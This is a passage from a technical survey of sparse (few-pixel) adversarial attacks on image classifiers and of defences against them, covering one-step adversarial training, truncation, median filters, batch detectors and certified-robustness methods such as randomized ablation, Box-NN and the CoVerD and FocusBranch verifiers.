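A hard label gives 100% to one class, while a soft label spreads some of the probability over the others. Zhong, Huang and Liu prove that soft labels lower the bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights. Mixing the loss on original images with the loss on attacked ones lowers the bound on jumps in the gradient. Their method, Fast-LS-l0, uses a one-step attack and combines three techniques:

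- The sTRADES loss includes the original images and uses the network's predictions on them as soft labels for the attacked ones.
- Self-adaptive training starts halfway through and replaces each label with 90% of the old label plus 10% of the current prediction. If the network keeps giving a dog photograph a 70% probability of "dog", the label falls from 100% to 97%, then to 94.3%.
- N-FGSM changes some randomly chosen pixels, up to twice the training budget, before the attack begins.

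The next table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after one-step training, against attacks that change at most 20 pixels. "Mixed loss" is a weighted average of the losses on original and attacked images, both computed with hard labels.

| Addition | sAT | Mixed loss | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% |
| Random pixels | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% |
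| Both | 43.8% | 39.2% | 63.0% |

The labels make the largest difference, but not all soft labels work. Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small probability, left robust accuracy at 0.0%.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Time | No attack | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES, 20 steps, with both additions | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
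| Fast-LS-l0, one step | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-l0 trains in less than a sixth of the time and comes within 2.5 points of the best 20-step result, but it scores seven points lower than plain sTRADES on unaltered images. On small traffic-sign images with a budget of 12 pixels, its better version scored 67.8%, about 10 points below the best 20-step network. On ImageNet-100, it trained in 44 hours, compared with about 359 for sTRADES.

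The choice of network can matter as much as these techniques. A small ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, reached 71.0% with one-step sTRADES alone and 78.6% with Fast-LS-l0. A small Swin Transformer reached 58.9% with Fast-LS-l0.

These figures come from sAA with free positions. If patches within the budget fool these networks as easily as they fool sTRADES, the true values are much lower.

### Truncation: ignoring the extreme terms

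A network can still rely on a handful of pixels after adversarial training. Truncation limits the influence of any few components by design. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) uses truncation in a linear classifier. Such a classifier normally multiplies each component by a weight and adds up the results. With truncation, it drops the k largest and the k smallest of these terms before adding up the rest.

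Take eight terms that support the correct class when their sum is positive:

> 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4

The plain sum is 2.8. An attacker who can change one term replaces the 0.9 with −10, which lowers the sum to −8.1. With truncation at k = 1, the classifier drops 0.9 and −0.4 from the original list and gets 2.3. After the attack, it drops −10 and 0.7, and the remaining terms add up to 1.2. Lowering the changed term to −1,000 would make no difference, because the classifier would still drop it.

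The lowest score an attacker can reach by changing k terms is the sum of the original terms without the 2k largest.

| k | Score without an attack | Lowest score after k changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Unlike a plain linear score, truncation limits the attacker even without an allowed range. But it works only if many components carry evidence for the label. The concentrated linear model in the section on rules had 24 non-zero weights, so dropping the 24 largest terms could remove all the information it uses about the image.

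Delgosha and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very many components, no classifier can do better than truncation combined with a filter that removes unreliable components. The proof requires two classes, with values normally distributed around each class's average and components that vary independently within each class.

In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), the same researchers study how to predict a two-valued label from d noisy measurements of it. As d grows, truncation can cancel the effect of up to about √d changes, and beyond that no classifier does better than guessing. The √d limit can't be taken as a safe budget for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072 and √d is about 55, because neighbouring pixels vary together and the images belong to ten classes.

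The theory does not cover deep networks either. Truncating the sums in the first layer limits how far k changes can move each of its outputs, but later layers can amplify many small shifts into an error. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues, 2022) combines truncation with adversarial training in neural networks and reports large improvements on MNIST and CIFAR. It appeared two years before Sparse-PGD, so its networks need retesting with current attacks.

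### Filtering out isolated pixels

A median filter applies a similar idea to the image before classification. It replaces each pixel's value with the median of the 3 x 3 square around it, which amounts to dropping the four largest and four smallest of the nine values. The filter therefore removes a single bright pixel on a plain background.

An attacker who knows about the median filter can group the changes. If at least five of the nine pixels in a 3 x 3 square have the same new colour, the median is that colour. A solid 4 x 5 block of changed pixels therefore loses only its four corners to the filter, so an attacker who can change 20 pixels keeps control of 16.

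The filter thus pushes attackers from scattered dots towards patches, which more often fooled the networks trained on scattered changes. It also blurs fine details that the classifier may need. A test of this defence has to attack the filter and the classifier together. Testing with images made to fool the classifier alone measures only how well the filter stops an attacker who doesn't expect it.

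### Detecting attacks in batches

The detector in *USAD* judges batches of inputs rather than single images. It compares a batch of incoming images with a set of images known to be unaltered, using the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, called features. It works as follows:

1. Measure how widely the features spread within each group. Attacks often change this spread.
2. Add random noise to each image several times and measure how its features vary. Attacked images often lie close to a boundary between classes, where the features tend to be less stable.
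3. Combine the differences between the two groups into one number, taking into account how the two measures vary together on unaltered images.
4. Mix the two groups, divide them at random many times and compute the same number for each division. Raise an alarm if the real number exceeds 95% of the random ones.

The last step limits false alarms to 5% of unaltered batches. A service that receives 10,000 images a day in batches of 50 would still get about 10 false alarms daily. An alarm doesn't show which images were attacked, and harmless changes, such as a switch to night-time photographs, can also trigger one.

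On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested the detector against Sparse-PGD attacks that changed 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels, and it caught essentially 100% of the batches. This test follows the protocol of the main experiments, which use batches of 50 images, all of them attacked.

Mixed batches, in which only some images are attacked, are much harder to detect. In tests using an ordinary PGD attack with an l∞ limit of 4/255, the detector caught 90.0% of batches in which 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35.0% of those in which 20% were. Larger batches improved detection, but it remained poor when only 1% to 2% of the images were attacked. An attacker who needs just one wrong answer can submit one altered image among 49 ordinary ones.

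### Did the attacker know about the detector?

In the sparse test, Sparse-PGD was designed only to fool the classifier, not to avoid the detector. For the l∞ attack, *USAD* also reports a version designed both to cause errors and to keep the detector's measurements close to normal. The next table shows the share of batches detected when the attack does not account for the detector and when it does. In each row, the attack targets the statistic that the detector uses.

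| Detector | 10 images per batch | 50 images per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of features only | 100% → 18.6% | 100% → 61.4% |
| Stability under noise only | 48.6% → 38.8% | 100% → 91.4% |
| Both combined | 100% → 81.8% | 100% → 100% |

The combined detector holds up well in large batches. But a perfect detection score can mean little if the attacker hasn't taken the detector into account. The feature-spread detector caught every batch of 10 until the attacker did so, and then it missed four out of five.

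Many different sets of pixels may fool the classifier, so an l0 attacker can adapt to a detector by looking for a set whose features appear normal. Sparse-RS could do this without gradients by adding the detector's score to the margin it minimises. The attacker could also continue after the first misclassification and move the input further from the class boundary, where features are usually more stable under noise.

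The figure of nearly 100% therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the detector or can't adapt to it. Robust accuracy is meant to measure the worst case, so a tester can't combine the two figures to claim that the detector stops nearly all remaining attacks. The tester would have to run a sparse attack against the whole system and count a success whenever the classifier is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the attack. The test should include batches with only one or two attacked images, because the attacker decides how many to send.

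## Proofs that no k changes can alter a prediction

A certificate is a proof, for one image and one model, that no change to k or fewer components can alter the prediction. Failed attacks don't prove this, because a better attack might still succeed.

Certified accuracy at k is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate for k changes. The true robust accuracy is at least this high and at most the accuracy under any attack. If the model still classifies 70 of 100 images correctly under the strongest attacks, and proofs cover 55 of them, the true figure is between 55% and 70%. The other 15 images may have adversarial examples that the attacks missed, or they may be safe even though the proof method can't show it.

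Some researchers design a new classifier that limits the influence of any k components. Others take an ordinary trained network and prove that changing at most k components of an input cannot alter the network's prediction.

### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify an image by a vote:

1. Make many copies of the image. In each copy, keep r pixels chosen at random and blank out the rest.
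2. Let a network trained on such copies label each one.
3. Predict the label with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi store a grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) so that the network can distinguish a blank pixel from a black one. Black becomes (0, 1), white becomes (1, 0), and a blank pixel is (0, 0).

Suppose an attacker changes k of the image's d pixels. A copy that keeps none of these pixels is the same before and after the attack, so its vote can't change. Only copies that keep at least one changed pixel can vote differently. Their share is

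> Δ = 1 − C(d − k, r) / C(d, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The fraction is the chance that all r kept pixels come from the d − k unchanged ones. It is the same whichever pixels the attacker picks and whatever colours they get.

In the worst case, every affected copy voted for the correct class before the attack and votes for another class afterwards. If the correct class had a share p of the votes, it still has at least p − Δ. It is certain to win if this exceeds one half, so the certificate requires

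> p > 0.5 + Δ

### The vote on MNIST

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the best setting keeps 45 of them. If the attacker changes eight pixels, the chance that a copy keeps none of the eight is

> (739/784) × (738/783) × ... × (732/777) = 0.622

so about 38% of the copies contain a changed pixel. The correct class therefore needs about 88% of the votes.

| Changed pixels | Copies affected | Votes needed |
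|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | no certificate possible |

With 45 kept pixels, even a unanimous vote proves robustness to only 11 changes. Keeping fewer pixels reduces the number of affected copies but gives the network less information. With 20 kept pixels, accuracy without an attack falls to 90.3%, and the median certificate (the largest k for which at least half of all test images are correctly classified and certified) is three pixels. With 100, accuracy rises to 98.8%, but the median certificate is only four.

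### Estimating the vote from a sample

There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of 784 pixels, too many to count every vote. Levine and Feizi instead use 1,000 random copies to find the leading class and 10,000 new ones to estimate its share of the votes. From the second sample they calculate a lower bound on the true share with 95% confidence, which must exceed 0.5 + Δ for the proof to hold.

Suppose the correct class gets 8,800 of the 10,000 votes. Its observed share, 88.0%, is just above the 87.8% needed to certify eight pixels, but the lower bound is about 87.5%, so the certificate fails. With 8,900 votes, the lower bound is about 88.5% and the certificate holds. If the sample had only 1,000 copies, 890 votes wouldn't be enough, because the lower bound would be about 87%.

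95% confidence means that the calculation has at most a 5% chance of overstating the true share for a given image, not that 5% of attacks within the budget succeed. Levine and Feizi also tried 99.9% confidence with 100,000 copies in the second sample, and the median certificates on MNIST and ImageNet stayed the same.

The certificate applies to the vote over all possible copies, but the classifier has to sample copies for ordinary predictions too. If the sample doesn't clearly show which class leads, the classifier gives no answer, which happened on 0.45% of unaltered MNIST images.

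### Results and cost

| Data set | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The vote lowers accuracy by about 15 points on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best sparse adversarial training lowered it by only about four points on CIFAR-10, but gave no proof of robustness. The ImageNet result comes from 400 images. The median certificate is low partly because the classifier gets 39% of these images wrong, and those count as having no certificate. Among the correctly classified images, the median is 33 pixels.

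Part of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. The network labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images, although it had probably never seen the same selection of pixels twice. A network that generalised better would give the correct class more votes and therefore produce larger certificates.

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with the pointwise attack, on 275 images. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with nine for an ordinary network. Half of the images are provably safe against eight changes. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that every affected copy switches its vote, although one changed pixel among 45 will often make no difference. The attack is also old, and a stronger search might need far fewer than 31 changes.

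### Comparing with the runner-up

Requiring more than half of the votes is stricter than necessary when the other votes are spread over many classes. Levine and Feizi also give a condition that requires the leading class to beat the runner-up by more than 2Δ. If the leading class has 85% of the votes and the runner-up has 3%, the majority rule certifies seven pixels on MNIST and the runner-up rule certifies eight. They used the majority rule because the alternative needs reliable bounds for every class at once, which makes each bound less precise.

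Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) derive a sharper guarantee for the same kind of vote in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*. "Almost tight" means that the vote shares alone could guarantee robustness to at most slightly more changes. The proof also covers classifiers that return several labels, and the k in the title is the number of labels, not of changes. On ImageNet, the correct label provably stays among the top three for 69.2% of images when the attacker changes five pixels. This figure can't be compared directly with accuracy for a single label, which is harder to guarantee.

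*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) reports a comparison in which the sharper analysis raises the median certificate on MNIST from 8 to 10 pixels.

### Votes from separate groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid sampling by dividing the pixels into groups that don't overlap. A network labels the image once for each group, using only the pixels in that group, and the most frequent label becomes the prediction. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so changing k pixels can alter at most k of these labels.

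Suppose 784 pixels are split into 56 groups of 14, with every 56th pixel in the same group. The correct class gets 40 votes and the runner-up gets nine. Each pixel is in only one group, so changing it can move at most one vote from the correct class to the runner-up. After 15 changes, the correct class still wins by at least 25 to 24, but 16 changes could reverse the order. The certificate is therefore 15 pixels, and it holds with certainty. Randomized ablation with 14 kept pixels and the same vote shares would certify 13 under the majority rule, even without sampling error.

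The group vote also needs only 56 runs of the network in this example, compared with 11,000 for a randomized ablation certificate. Pal and colleagues report a median certificate of 9 pixels on MNIST for the plain vote and 12 for a version that adds a run-off between the leading classes.

### Box-NN: the nearest box

The theorem from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* predicts that most images are vulnerable if they are spread widely over the space of possible inputs. Pal and colleagues prove a kind of converse. If a classifier withstands k changes on all but a small share δ of the data, then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the images lies in a region with a volume of at most

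> A·exp(−k²/n)

where n is the number of components and A depends on the classifier. They call such data localized. Localization alone isn't enough, because the regions of two classes may overlap. But if the regions are also more than 2k changes apart, a classifier that withstands k changes exists.

Their classifier, Box-NN, applies this idea with boxes. Each box has a class label and a lower and upper limit for every component. The distance from an image to a box is the number of the image's components that fall outside the box's limits, and Box-NN predicts the label of the nearest box.

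Changing one component changes the distance to any box by at most one. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. An attacker who makes k changes can raise d₁ by k and lower d₂ by k, so the prediction is safe if

> k < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

Take the five-component input from the first section, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.3), and two boxes:

| Component | Value | Box A | Box B |
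|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.0 to 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.0 to 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 1.0 |

All five values lie in box A and none lie in box B, so d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 5. The prediction is A, and no two changes can alter it. Moving three components into box B's limits makes d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 2, so the prediction becomes B.

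Box-NN has a median certificate of 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than the best group vote. On Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), its median is 22, compared with 16 for randomized ablation. However, it is less accurate than some of the voting methods when the attacker can change few pixels or none. Pal and colleagues found the boxes hard to learn on more complicated data and report results only for these two data sets.

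### Features, words and fields

The proofs for randomized ablation and for separate groups don't depend on what values a component can take, so they hold equally for yes-or-no features, table fields and words.

In 2019, Lee and colleagues published a related method for components with a finite list of values. It keeps each component with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random other value from the list. Replacing a yes-or-no feature means flipping it. Nothing marks which values were replaced, so each copy gives the network less information than an ablated copy does. In an ImageNet-sized example by Levine and Feizi, where both methods kept about a tenth of the values, a randomized copy carried about 51,000 bits of information about the original image and an ablated copy about 116,000. The median certificate on MNIST was four pixels for random replacement and eight for ablation.

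These votes work poorly when only a few components carry the evidence. To certify 20 changes, each copy can keep at most 3.4% of the components, because otherwise more than half of the copies would contain a changed component. The average malicious app in the DREBIN collection has 62 of about 545,000 features, so a typical copy would keep about two of them. The detector would then have to label nearly all copies correctly to certify 20 changes. Every copy can also include the features that the attacker cannot change without weakening the guarantee, which would help if those features carry enough evidence.

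For text, the guarantee covers any replacement word, including those that reverse the meaning. If a film review is certified as positive for one changed word, the classifier must still label it positive when "dreadful" replaces "superb". If the tester has a short list of permitted replacements, trying every combination, as with the nine-word review earlier, gives a more suitable proof.

### Certificates for patches

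A certificate for 25 pixels covers a 5 x 5 patch, but it also has to cover every attack that scatters its changes across the image. If the attacker can only use a patch, this makes it much weaker than a certificate for patches alone could be. Levine and Feizi (2020) measured the difference in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* by comparing randomized ablation with a vote designed for patches.

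In the patch version, each copy keeps a band of neighbouring columns instead of scattered pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 possible bands four columns wide, counting those that wrap around the edge. A patch five columns wide touches eight of them, or 25%. If each copy instead kept 128 scattered pixels, the same number as in a band, it would contain at least one of 25 changed pixels about 97% of the time, and no certificate would be possible.

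| Data set | Method | Accuracy without an attack | Certified against a 5 x 5 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ablation, 5 pixels kept | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| MNIST | column bands | 96.5% | 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ablation, 25 pixels kept | 68.3% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | column bands | 83.8% | 57.6% |

The table shows the setting with the highest certified accuracy for each method. If ablation keeps 25 pixels on MNIST or 50 on CIFAR-10, it certifies no images.

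Part of the improvement comes from counting all votes instead of sampling them. On CIFAR-10, a sampled version of the column vote certified 50.4% of images, and the exact count certified 57.4%. On MNIST, letting the network abstain on a band also helps, because many bands are completely black. Abstaining, together with the option to vote for several classes, raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%.

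On ImageNet, the column vote certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42 x 42 pixels and correctly classified 44.6% of unaltered images.

The patch certificates don't hold for scattered changes. On CIFAR-10, an attacker can touch all 32 bands by changing eight pixels, one in every fourth column. A certified accuracy of 57.6% against a 25-pixel patch therefore gives no guarantee against changes to eight pixels in arbitrary positions.

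### Checking an ordinary network

The methods described so far replace the classifier. To prove that no k changes can alter an ordinary network's prediction, a verifier (a program that searches for a proof) has to show that no set of k pixels can alter it. Checking larger sets can save much of this work. For example, proving that the prediction stays the same whatever values 34 particular pixels take also proves it for all 46,376 sets of four pixels among them.

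The larger sets must together contain every possible set of k pixels. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. For seven pixels and k = 2, these seven sets are enough:

> {1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}

For an input with seven components and k = 2, seven sets of three components can cover all 21 pairs, so the verifier needs seven checks instead of 21. If it can't prove the set {1,2,4} safe, it checks the pairs {1,2}, {1,4} and {2,4} separately.

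*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* describes CoVerD, a verifier that works this way:

1. Test random sets of different sizes to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes.
2. Choose the covering with the shortest predicted total time.
3. Check each set with a fast method that approximates the network. It never accepts an unsafe set but may fail to prove a safe one.
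4. Split every set that fails into smaller sets that still cover all its subsets of k pixels.
5. If a set of exactly k pixels fails, use a slow exact solver, which either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example.

In one run with k = 4, CoVerD had to cover the roughly 16 billion sets of four pixels in an MNIST image. It could do this with 137,561 sets of about 41 pixels or 292,561 sets of about 34. It chose the smaller sets because 94% of them passed the fast check, compared with 66% of the larger ones. The proof took 659,326 checks and 23.5 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards, and never needed the exact solver.

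CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than its predecessor, Calzone, at proving robustness to changes in up to four pixels, and 5.1 times faster for up to five. On three networks, with limits of five and six pixels, it reached an answer within five hours in 73% of cases. Some six-pixel proofs took at most 42 minutes.

### FocusBranch

CoVerD's fast check allows all 34 pixels in a set to change, although the attacker can change only four. A later version allows only k of them to change, which makes the proofs easier. Deng and colleagues' verifier, FocusBranch, adds another way to split the problem. It can first try to bound the effect of all k-pixel attacks together, using the rule from the first section that the most k changes can lower a linear score is the sum of the k largest falls from single changes.

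If this bound is too loose, FocusBranch splits the attacks into cases, each specifying one pixel that is changed. In the five-component model, the largest falls were 2.1 and 1.8, so the bound for two changes is 3.9. If component 3 is one of the two, it lowers the score by at most 0.5, so the bound drops to 2.6. FocusBranch can prove many cases immediately because one of the k changes goes to a pixel that has little effect. In the remaining cases, it specifies another changed pixel, and once it has specified all k, it uses an exact solver.

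FocusBranch can also start from a covering design, and it chooses between this and case splitting by sampling. On one network with k = 5, it proved 61 of 70 images robust with both approaches available, 56 with coverings alone and 49 with case splitting alone.

Across 11 networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it proved that no change to five or fewer pixels could alter the prediction for 641 of the 740 images on which an attack had failed. CoVerD did so for 100 images and its later version for 375. Each verifier had at most 30 minutes per image, compared with five hours in CoVerD's own tests.

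### Certified and attacked accuracy on the same network

Deng and colleagues attacked these networks with σ-zero before attempting any proofs. The table compares the results on four of the networks, with 100 images each. Each cell gives the robust accuracy under attack, then the certified accuracy.

| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 84% / 84% | 74% / 74% | 67% / 67% | 62% / 55% |
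| MNIST, fully connected | 91% / 91% | 82% / 81% | 68% / 47% | 59% / 13% |
| The same, after l0 adversarial training | 89% / 89% | 80% / 80% | 70% / 61% | 60% / 29% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 68% / 68% | 60% / 54% | 54% / 32% | 47% / 4% |

When the two numbers agree, they equal the exact robust accuracy on those images. At three pixels they agree on all 11 networks, so σ-zero found an adversarial example for every image that had one. This is stronger evidence of the attack's effectiveness than any comparison with other attacks, but it covers only small networks and greyscale images.

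At six pixels, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is often wide, and the table doesn't show whether the attack missed adversarial examples or the proof failed on robust inputs. The time limit probably explains much of the gap, because the number of pixel sets grows more than a hundredfold from five pixels to six. Training can also make proofs easier without making the model much harder to attack. At five pixels, adversarial training raised the fully connected network's certified accuracy by 14 points but its accuracy under attack by only two.

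Colour images and larger networks are much harder to verify. On a CIFAR-10 network with k = 3, the attack failed on five of 10 images. FocusBranch proved four of those five robust, in an average of five minutes each. On the largest MNIST network, with about 35,000 neurons, it proved eight of nine images robust, in 13 minutes each. The usual CIFAR-10 test budgets of 20 or 24 pixels are far too large for this kind of proof.

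A tester with a small network can attack it first, then run a verifier on the images the attack didn't break. The tester should report how many images were broken, proved robust and left undecided. For the Fashion-MNIST network with up to six pixels changed, 53 images were misclassified before or after the attack, four were proved robust and 43 remained undecided. Deng and colleagues' overall success rate of 87.8% covers only images the attack didn't break, so it isn't a certified accuracy.
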